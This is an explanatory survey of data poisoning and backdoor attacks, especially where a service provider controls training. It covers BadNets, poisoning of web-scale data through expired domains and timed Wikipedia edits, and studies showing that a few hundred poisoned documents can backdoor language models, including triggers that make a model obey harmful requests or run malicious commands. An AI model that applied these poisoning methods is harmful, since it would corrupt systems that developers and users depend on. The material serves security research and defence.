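# Data poisoning when a service provider trains the model: control of the dataset and control of the learning algorithm

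## Who supplies the data and who runs the training

Data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Spam filters were an early target. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe a possible attack in which a company floods a customer's inbox with junk mail that mentions a competitor by name. The customer's filter learns to associate that name with junk, then sends the competitor's genuine promotions to the spam folder. The attacker can do this just by sending mail, without touching the filter's code, because the filter trains on the mail it receives.

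In most poisoning research, an attacker slips bad examples into a dataset and an honest party trains on them. *SCR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect poisoned images, is typical. Its attacker can alter some of the training images and, where needed, their labels, but has no control over the model or the training procedure, which the defender runs.

Many organisations that want a model pay someone else to train it, because they don't own the hardware and often lack the skills. In this arrangement, called delegated (or outsourced) training, a provider runs the training for a client, the party that will use the model. A malicious provider controls the training itself, so it has no separate trainer to deceive.

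### What goes into a trained model

One line of notation helps to keep track of who can do what:

θ = A(D; r)

Suppose a bank wants a program to approve or refuse loans and starts with a very small one. The program multiplies the applicant's income by one number and the requested amount by another, adds a third number, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. Those three numbers are the weights, θ. Training means finding good values for them.

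D is the dataset, which for the bank is its record of past loans, each with an income, an amount and a label ("repaid" or "defaulted"). A is the learning algorithm. It includes the architecture (here a weighted sum of two inputs, elsewhere a network with many layers) and the loss, which is the penalty for each wrong or unsure answer on a past loan. It also includes the optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty, and settings such as the size of each adjustment and when to stop. The training randomness, r, consists of the random numbers that set the starting weights and shuffle the order of the loans.

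The value of r matters when training a neural network. Neural networks can have millions of weights, nobody can solve the minimisation exactly, and where the optimiser ends up depends on where it started. Ignoring r would be fine for the three-weight model, since with the standard loss there is normally one best answer and any sensible optimiser ends up close to it.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much random initialization alone changes a model's predictions on medical images. They took networks already trained on general images, replaced the last layer with random numbers, and trained the whole network. They did this fifty times for each pairing of dataset and architecture, changing only those random numbers. Except for two models in one pairing, no model's accuracy was statistically distinguishable from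 that of the best in its set. Yet the fifty models did not all agree on 1.2% of cases in the most consistent pairing, which used blood-cell images, and on 50% in one of the breast-ultrasound pairings. The test results are fairly weak evidence that the models were equally accurate, since accuracy within one breast-ultrasound set varied by as much as 16% and the test still found no difference. But a client with a modest amount of test data would have the same difficulty telling the models apart by accuracy.

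*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar result for models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. When the researchers altered the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests, some decisions changed in each of two models that differed only in their random seed, but mostly for different patients. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives an illustration from lending, in which one model denies a loan that another, equally accurate model would approve.

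These results show that accuracy does not determine θ, and that changing r alone, with D and A fixed, can change individual decisions. They are not evidence that an attacker can steer the outcome for a customer of the attacker's choosing, because nobody tampered with the models and Lockfisch and colleagues found that the disagreement was concentrated on particular cases rather than spread evenly.

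### Poisoning, backdoors and threat models

In this notation, data poisoning is an attack that alters D. The poison fraction is the share of D that the attacker controls, so 50 fake records among 10,000 make a poison fraction of 0.5%. Model poisoning instead alters the code of A, the random numbers r, or the weights θ. The US standards agency NIST makes nearly the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which defines data poisoning as control of part of the training data and model poisoning as control of the model and its parameters.

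Attackers also have different goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, separates indiscriminate poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything, from targeted poisoning, which makes it wrong about a few specific inputs picked in advance. A backdoor, which is more flexible than either, is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen or altered. The input property that activates it is called the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular string of digits in a form. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) scores such attacks with two numbers, both of which the attacker wants to be high: accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wanted.

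Data poisoning is only one way to create a backdoor, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, name malicious code and direct changes to the weights as two others.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and whom everybody trusts. What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change need separate entries, because an attacker can have one without the other. For example, a bank employee with read-only access to the training code knows the learning algorithm A but can't change anything. A fraudster who takes out and repays a string of small loans, just to put misleading records in the bank's files, changes the dataset D and may not know anything about A.

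Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. The capabilities are control of the training data, the labels, the model, the source code (for example, the random number generator) and the inputs at the time of use, plus the ability to send queries. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through gray-box to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing.

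Papers differ in what they mean by "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box". Abad and colleagues classify attackers by access and control together, so one of their gray-box attackers can insert examples into part of the data but cannot control the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the terms to the examiner rather than the attacker. A black-box detector can only query the delivered model, while a white-box detector sees its architecture and weights. A "white-box" result can therefore concern either an unusually strong attacker or an unusually well-equipped client.

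### Four arrangements

Which of D, A, r and θ an attacker can reach depends mostly on how the parties divide the work. Four divisions cover most of the cases in the literature.

| Arrangement | D | A | r | θ | Possible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client trains on outside data | Outsiders supply some or all of it; the client can inspect and clean it | Client | Client | Client computes it | A data supplier |
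| Client sends data and a specification | Client supplies it; the provider can alter or replace it | Client specifies it; the provider runs it, or something else | Provider, unless the client finds a way to fix it | Provider returns it | The provider |
| Client sends only a task | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider returns it | The provider |
| Honest provider trains on a customer's upload | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider computes it | The customer, or whoever supplied the customer's data |

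Li and colleagues drew up a similar table, with rows for outside datasets, outside platforms and outside models. They found that with each successive row, the attacker can do more and the defender can do less. In their account, a malicious provider of an outside platform can change the data and the training schedule but not the model's architecture, because the client would notice.

Even when a client sends clean data and a careful specification, θ = A(D; r) describes only the training the client ordered. The provider can train on a different dataset, run a different algorithm, choose r deliberately, or write the weights by hand. In every case, the client receives a file of numbers in the agreed format. Cinà and colleagues note in their survey that the client never learns which dataset the provider used.

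A provider that controls both the dataset and the learning algorithm may still attack only through the data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes two victims, one who downloads a poisoned public dataset and one who has clean data and a chosen architecture but outsources the training for lack of computing power. In both cases the attacker adds a trigger to some examples, relabels them, and lets otherwise standard training run.

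A client who sends only a task is worse off in a less obvious way. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish a provider who supplies only computing power from one who also supplies expertise. If the bank has specified D and A, someone could in principle check the provider's work against that procedure. But if the bank has said only "build us a good loan classifier", there is no procedure to check against, because the bank is paying the provider to choose the data, architecture and settings. A client who downloads a finished model from a public repository is in much the same position.

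When an honest provider trains on whatever a customer uploads, the threat comes from the customer. A malicious customer may control every example in D, whereas a fraudster might control only a few fake records, but the customer does not control the provider's code or random numbers.

### The bank's acceptance test

The bank example comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, where the bank hires a machine-learning company called Snoogle to train a classifier. This classifier is larger than the three-weight example and decides whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before paying, the bank runs an acceptance test, checking the delivered model on past loans that it has kept back from Snoogle. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the outsourced-training attack, the client runs the same kind of test and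 requires the model to reach a target accuracy.

The test catches indiscriminate poisoning that has made a model worse at everything, which is why Cinà and colleagues consider such attacks unworkable against a client who outsources, except for an attack that makes the model slow instead of inaccurate. A backdoored model can still pass. In the story, Snoogle builds the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that shows applicants which digits to write. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker needs some control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over training. Controlling the inputs is easy here because applicants fill in their own forms.

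The bank's test is unlikely to catch this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the bank holds back 2,000 loans for the test and an honest classifier would get 92% of them right, so the bank expects about 160 mistakes. Suppose also that Snoogle's trigger is an amount ending in 37.19. If the last four digits were spread evenly, one application in 10,000 would end that way by chance, though the true figure is probably much lower because people ask for round sums. Even at one in 10,000, the chance that none of the 2,000 test loans contains the trigger is 0.9999 to the power 2,000, or about 82%. If one does contain it, the classifier approves that loan, which is a mistake only if the loan should have been refused. That mistake would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, and the bank would see about 161 mistakes instead of 160.

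Enlarging the test set improves the chance of catching a rare trigger only slowly. If an event has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a trigger with a natural frequency of one in 10,000, the bank would need roughly 30,000 held-back loans to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Medical researchers use the same rule in reverse for side effects. If none of n patients has the reaction, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/n, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is free of the suspected effect. The bank's problem is harder because, unlike the medical researchers, it doesn't know what it is looking for, and a single wrong approval looks like any other error.

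A worse problem remains however much data the bank holds back. The 3/n limit applies to inputs that turn up by chance, at the same rate as in the test, but Snoogle's paying customers use the trigger deliberately. If 500 of them end their requested amount with 37.19, the bank makes 500 loans that Snoogle chose, however rare that ending was in the old records. Under the definition in NIST's glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal use for such an attack to work, so that it neither hurts ordinary performance nor makes users suspicious.

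Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider can plant a backdoor such that no efficient search using only queries will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This result applies even if the bank tries something cleverer than sampling old loans, such as changing applications slightly and watching for decisions that flip.

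## The attacker who controls only part of the data

The bank could drop Snoogle, train the loan classifier itself on its own machines with code it trusts, and still end up with a backdoored model if someone has tampered with its loan records. Poisoning research usually studies this setting, in which the attacker controls a limited share of D and an honest party controls A and r.

*DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) presents an attack that gives each image its own trigger, and explicitly limits what the attacker controls. The attacker may replace a fraction ρ of the training images and relabel them, but has no access to the training procedure, the architecture, the optimiser or the finished model's internals. The attacker must therefore anticipate how an honest trainer will use the bad examples.

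### Adding, altering and relabelling

Adding examples to a dataset is a different power from altering the ones already there. A fraudster who takes out 500 small loans and repays them adds 500 records to the bank's 10,000 honest ones, for a poison fraction of 500/10,500, or about 4.8%. A corrupt clerk who edits 500 of the existing records produces a poison fraction of 5% and also removes 500 honest records from the data.

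*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) treats bounded and unbounded alterations separately. In the bounded case, the attacker picks up to n examples, changes each feature by no more than a set amount, and may also change the label. In the unbounded case, the attacker replaces up to n examples with anything at all. The dataset stays the same size in both cases, so neither describes the fraudster exactly.

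An attacker may control some of the examples without controlling their labels. The clerk can take a loan that defaulted, change the amount so that it ends in 37.19, and mark it "repaid". The fraudster can't do that, because the bank writes "repaid" only when the money comes back. To teach the classifier that an amount ending in 37.19 means a safe loan, the fraudster has to borrow such amounts under risky-looking profiles and repay them. A clean-label attack leaves the labels alone, and a label-flipping attack changes only the labels.

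### Knowing the algorithm without controlling it

Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who has complete knowledge but can change only the data. The attacker sees the training data, the architecture, the settings, the starting weights, and every weight at each step of training. The optimiser processes examples in small groups called batches, and each poisoned example must take the same position in the same batch as the example it replaces. In the notation used earlier, the attacker knows r exactly but can't alter it.

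Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything because they want to certify that no attack within the budget can succeed, and such a guarantee also covers attackers who know less. But the guarantee holds only for the random seed that set the starting weights and the order of the data. If the provider reshuffles the examples, the certificate no longer applies, even if the records are unchanged.

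Real attackers know much less, but they can often guess what they don't know. Wang and colleagues design their triggers using a stand-in classifier that the attacker trains on clean data. In their tests on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, the stand-in was a smaller network from the same family as the victim's.

### The attack as a two-level problem

The attacker's task has a standard mathematical form, with one optimisation inside another:

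choose D′ from T(D) to maximise J(θ′),

subject to θ′ being the θ that minimises L(θ; D′).

T(D) is the set of datasets that the attacker could produce from the clean dataset D, given the budget and any restriction on labels. For the clerk, T(D) contains every version of the bank's records with at most 500 edited.

J is the attacker's objective, which scores the finished model. Snoogle's objective would be the share of applications ending in 37.19 that the model approves. It might also include a penalty for lost accuracy on ordinary applications, since the bank would reject an inaccurate model. Someone who only wanted to hurt the bank would use the model's error rate as J.

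The second line describes the victim, an honest trainer who looks for the weights that minimize L, the total penalty on the poisoned records. The trainer doesn't know about J. The attacker chooses D′ before training and has to accept whatever θ′ training produces.

The problem is hard because the attacker can't score a candidate D′ without knowing which model it would produce. For the three-weight loan program, the attacker could retrain the model for each candidate. For a large network, a single training run may take a lot of computation, and there are too many possible datasets to try them all, so attackers use shortcuts. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim learns perfectly, meaning that its model ends up with the correct probabilities for the poisoned data. They can then write the solution to the second line as a formula.

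Sosnin and colleagues avoid the shortcut by replacing "the θ that minimises L" with the weights that the actual training run would return, A(D′; r) in the earlier notation. This is closer to practice, because training a neural network usually stops short of the true minimum. They write every step of training as a constraint in one large optimisation problem and use a solver on it. If the solver finishes, it returns the worst possible attack and a proof that no allowed attack does more damage. So far this has worked only for small, linear models.

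A malicious provider doesn't face this problem. The second line assumes that whoever trains the model does so honestly on D′, but a malicious provider can ignore that assumption and choose θ′ directly.

### How much corruption any learner can survive

The two-level problem describes an attack on one particular trainer. Another trainer might resist it, for instance by discarding odd-looking records. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit that applies to every trainer. If the corrupted share of the examples is ε/(1+ε) or more, no trainer can guarantee an error rate below ε. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, for example, the corrupted share must be less than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%.

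The proof can be carried out with a loan example. Suppose two rules for who repays agree about everyone except seasonal workers, who make up 5% of applicants. Under one rule they repay, and under the other they default. The bank collects 20,000 honest records, including 1,000 of seasonal workers. The attacker adds 1,000 more records of seasonal workers, all with the opposite label.

The bank now has 21,000 records, including 1,000 seasonal workers who repaid and 1,000 who defaulted. It would have the same records if the other rule were true and the attacker had faked the other half of the seasonal workers' records. The bank therefore cannot tell from the data which rule is right, and whatever its classifier predicts for seasonal workers, it gets 5% of applicants wrong under one of the two rules. The attacker needed 1,000 of the 21,000 records, or 4.76%. In general, the attacker needs as many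 fake records as there are honest records of the disputed cases. If β is the corrupted share of all records and ε is the disputed share of the honest ones, then β = (1 − β)ε, so β = ε/(1+ε).

Collecting more data doesn't help the bank as long as the corrupted share stays the same. With ten times as many records, the attacker fakes ten times as many seasonal workers and the tie remains. The theorem describes a worst case, though, which requires a disputed group of the right size and an attacker who knows which group that is. A particular learner may also do badly below the limit, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

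### Why a backdoor needs far less

The 5% in this example refers to mistakes on ordinary applicants. A backdoor causes mistakes on inputs that are rare in ordinary data, so the attacker has few honest records to match. If one loan in 10,000 ends in 37.19 by chance, the bank's 20,000 honest records include about two such loans, and two fake records would equal them in number. The attacker would probably need more than two, because a real classifier is unlikely to learn a pattern from only four loans.

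The formula that Wang and colleagues derive from their perfect-learner assumption makes the same point with probabilities. Take an input that a clean model would never assign to the attacker's target class. Let p be how common such inputs are among clean examples and p′ how common they are among triggered ones. The poisoned model assigns the input to the target class with probability

ρp′ / ((1 − ρ)p + ρp′).

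With a poison fraction ρ of 1%, an input that is equally common among triggered and clean examples gets a probability of 1%, and the attack fails on it. If the input is a thousand times more common among triggered examples, the probability is about 91%. Wang and colleagues therefore push their triggered images towards regions where clean images are scarce. They report attack success above 99% on four image datasets before the victim applies any defence.

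Wang and colleagues also had to leave a rival attack, LIRA, out of their main comparison. LIRA optimises the trigger and the model together, which requires control of training, and they note that the usual notion of a poisoning rate doesn't apply to it.

### Why researchers trust the trainer

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) is for engineers who want to know how easily their own training set-up picks up a backdoor. It assumes that whoever runs the training is honest, whether that is the engineers' own company or an outside firm, and it excludes attacks on the training infrastructure. Its threat model therefore covers a client who delegates training to an honest provider.

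The reasons for assuming that an attacker controls only part of the data are mostly practical. Companies collect training data from large numbers of users, by scraping social media or paying crowds of contributors, and practitioners regard poisoning by some of those users as a credible threat. Compromising one account may be easy, but compromising thousands means creating them, maintaining them and getting past moderators, so the resources an attacker needs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised. Attacks that change the loss or read the gradients (which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight) work only if someone has already broken into the training environment.

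The natural measure of safety is how much data an attacker has to compromise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure this with the resistance point, the share of poisoned data at which a backdoor's success rises steeply. They poison a growing share of the data and, as a simple estimate, take the share at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. Since nobody knows which backdoor an attacker will choose, they test with a deliberately easy one, a patch that covers 5% of the input. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the resistance point was 0.006% of the training set, or three images.

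One defence is to search for training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that make the model slower to pick up rare patterns. These settings raised the resistance point by a factor of three to five, with a small loss of accuracy. Engineers can adjust them without changing the training code, whereas most published defences require code changes that commercial training services often don't permit. But the settings are part of the learning algorithm, so a client who finds resistant settings and sends them to a provider is protected only if the provider uses them.

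Studies usually test small poison fractions because they make the same assumption that the attacker is an outsider. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly used 5% or less because an attacker who doesn't run the training has to avoid alerting the person who does. A malicious model builder doesn't have to hide the poisoning from a separate trainer and can poison the entire dataset. A defence's success at 5% may therefore be very weak evidence that it would protect a client from a dishonest provider.

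### Getting bad data into a web-scale dataset

For years, papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change some of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider would actually do it.

An attacker can exploit the way large image datasets reach their users. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each image, and users have to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired since the list came out, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, they bought some expired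 domains, returned only error messages, and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This attacker can't change the captions, because those are in the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for captions that already named the class they wanted and bought the domains that hosted the matching images. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. Replacing the same number of images made the model flag a chosen picture as unsafe for work in more than 90% of cases.

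Another attack uses Wikipedia, where editors typically undo vandalism within minutes. Most people who train on Wikipedia use official snapshots instead of the live site. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a bad edit just before the process reaches a page. Editors soon undo the edit on the site, but it stays in the snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted checks that let downloaders verify that an image hasn't changed.

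Text posted on a web page may never reach a model, because developers filter what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chances for comments posted under articles and blog posts. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of crawled pages. About 72% of the comments they inserted in a simulation survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comment sections, so the attacker would need to post only that many comments. The estimate is based on one openly published filtering process, and companies that keep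 theirs private may filter more or less strictly.

### A fixed number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier experiments on language models had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, typically 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents, and large models seemed comparatively safe. The study tested whether an attack's success actually depends on the percentage.

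The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest model's dataset had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

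Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already indicated noticeably degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, with no visible effect on the attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training corpus.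 That share is more than a thousand times what was enough for the largest model.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) likewise found across 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, although no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor.

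The language-switching experiments showed one exception. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them to work. They guess that a model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data, and that crowding the examples together wastes some of them. Whoever runs the training, not an outside attacker, chooses the batches.

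If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, adding clean data is a weak defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggested adding data from trusted sources to reduce the attacker's share. Their experiments used other models and tasks, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but relying on that advice would be risky, at least for language models.

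The figure of 250 also may not hold for every attack and model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is easy to learn, and 13 billion parameters is well below the size of the leading models. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison, and whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

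In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a language model that carries out commands on a computer, run a malicious command when it met a trigger. They poisoned only the initial training text, then trained the model further on clean data. They counted a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When they poisoned 0.1% of the text, the largest model reached 93% with one kind of trigger and about 10% with another.

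Some of their results also fit poorly with the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same kind of trigger, the attack success rate was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. The rates should have been closer if only the number of poisoned documents mattered. But each comes from a single run, and when Hu and colleagues repeated other runs, changing the random seed alone could move the success rate from 0.3% to 9.4%. The zero success rate at 250 documents suggests that the number needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants, but it doesn't directly refute Souly and colleagues, because the target behaviour was harder to instil and had to persist through more training.

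The share of the data that an attacker poisons still matters when the aim is to damage a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, and the exponent varied with model size and training length. This fits Kearns and Li's argument that an attacker who wants mistakes on ordinary inputs has to compete with correct examples of those inputs. Adding clean data should therefore help against that kind of attacker.

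## The 2017 threat model for outsourced training

An attacker who controls only part of the data has to work through an honest trainer. In August 2017, Gu and colleagues considered the case where the trainer is the attacker. They noted that earlier poisoning research typically let the attacker influence a share of the training data "but not change the training algorithm itself". They thought this sensible for models that take little computation to train, since few people would outsource the work. But training a deep neural network could take weeks on many processors, and many researchers were already renting them. Two days before the submission deadline of the field's largest conference that year, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors rose to $144 an hour, the maximum possible.

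### What the client sends and what comes back

Gu and colleagues call the client the user and the provider the trainer. The client tells the provider how many layers the network should have, how large each layer should be and what function each neuron should apply. The cloud services they have in mind also take the client's training data. The provider returns a set of weights, θ′.

The client doesn't fully trust the provider, so it measures the network's accuracy on a held-out set V and accepts the network only if

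accuracy(θ′, V) ≥ a*.

The target a* can come from the client's knowledge of the task, from a contract, or from the accuracy of a simpler model that the client trains in-house. A target based on a simpler model may be lower than the accuracy an honestly trained network would reach. If the bank's own simple model gets 88% of past loans right and an honestly trained network would get 92%, the provider's backdoor can lower accuracy by up to four points and the provider still gets paid.

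A malicious provider wants the network to pass this test but give a different answer from an honestly trained one whenever the trigger is present. The different answer can be a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, or any wrong answer.

The provider may change the training procedure however it likes. Gu and colleagues say it can add examples with labels of its choice, change settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and set the returned weights by hand. In the notation used earlier, the provider controls D, A and θ. They don't mention the random numbers r, but a provider who can make arbitrary changes to training can choose those too.

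The provider can't see V, so it can't tune the network to the client's test. It also can't change the architecture, because the client specified it and would notice. If it could, the easiest attack would be to train a normal network, attach a second one that detects the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the first network's output when the trigger appears. Instead, the provider has to fit all of this into the weights of the network that the client ordered. The experiments tested whether that is possible.

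### The client who downloads a model

In the second scenario, the client downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it to a new task through transfer learning. The client keeps many of the weights and retrains the others, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original.

In transfer learning, the client can test the network on the original task after downloading it and on the new task after retraining it. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Gu and colleagues require a malicious network to pass both tests and still misbehave on triggered inputs after the retraining. Fully outsourced training is a special case in which the new task is the same as the original one and the client does no retraining. Transfer learning is harder for the attacker because the client does some of the training, on data the attacker never touches.

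### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly when trained normally. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that no ordinary digit would activate the backdoor.

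To plant the backdoor, they picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a wrong label, and retrained the network on the enlarged dataset. In one version, they trained the network to misread one digit as another whenever the trigger appeared, and they tried all 90 pairs. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the poisoned images, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On triggered images, even the least successful of the 90 attacks failed only 0.09% of the time.

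In the all-to-all version, the network was trained to read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 4 became a 5. This is harder because the network still has to recognise the original digit to give the next one. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images, close to the honestly trained network's 0.5% error on clean ones. Its own error on clean images was again slightly lower than the honestly trained network's, so a client who judged these networks by accuracy would have had no reason to reject them.

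Gu and colleagues also varied the poison fraction, using 10%, 33% and 50%. More poison raised the error on clean images and lowered it on triggered ones. The attack already worked at 10%, the smallest fraction they tried, so their results don't show how much poison it needs. In their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks*, Severi and Oprea (2021) call 10% a very large amount of poison. It would be a large amount for an outsider, but a provider can produce it with a few lines of code.

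### Traffic signs

The next target was a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. Its dataset had 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues pasted the stickers digitally onto stop signs in the training images and relabelled those signs as speed limits.

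The three backdoored networks misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that a backdoor learned from digitally pasted stickers can work with a physical sticker.

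On clean signs, the backdoored networks matched the honest network less closely than they had on the digits. The honest network's average accuracy was 90.0%. The yellow-square and flower networks scored 89.3% and 90.2%, but the bomb network scored 87.1%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the honest network. A client with a target of 85% on average would have accepted all three. Setting a separate target for each class would be an easy improvement and might have caught the bomb network. It probably wouldn't have caught the flower network, whose accuracy on its worst class fell by only 3.6 points.

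In another attack, the network was trained to assign signs with a sticker to a random wrong class. It classified only 1.3% of these signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honest network, so little of the drop in accuracy came from the sticker covering part of the sign.

Gu and colleagues then found three groups of neurons in this network that became active only when a sticker was present. These neurons were in the last layer that extracts visual features, and the researchers used them to strengthen their next attack.

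### From American signs to Swedish ones

In the download scenario, a hypothetical client adapts the backdoored American network to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The client keeps the layers that extract visual features and retrains the three final layers from scratch, using only clean Swedish images.

Before publishing the American network, from which the Swedish networks are built, the attacker can multiply the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor k. Those neurons then respond more strongly to a sticker.

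| Swedish network built from | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network, no scaling | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored network, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without scaling, the backdoor survived the retraining but was much weaker. The network still classified most stickered signs correctly, and on clean signs it was more accurate than the honestly trained network. Scaling made the trigger far more damaging but reduced accuracy on clean signs. At k = 100 the drop was about 13 points, which a client with a reasonable idea of what to expect would probably notice.

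The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy drop of 25%. This figure appears to come from k = 20, where accuracy on stickered signs was 25.1 points below the honest network's. By the same comparison, the drop without scaling was 8.6 points. Most of the 25-point drop therefore depended on editing the weights by hand, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

The backdoor's survival also depended on which layers the client retrained. Severi and Oprea think it would most likely have disappeared if the client had continued training all the layers, but they said this in answer to a question in class and report no experiment. Hu and colleagues later found evidence against this in language models, where some of their backdoors survived further training on clean data.

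This scenario also requires someone to download the malicious network, so Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository. A repository can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, so that users can check that they received the file its author uploaded. In the 2019 version of their paper, they reported that 20 of the 27 model pages they checked listed no hash. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. Keras, a widely used programming library, had a bug that kept it from comparing hashes, so a model still loaded after the researchers replaced its correct hash with zeros.

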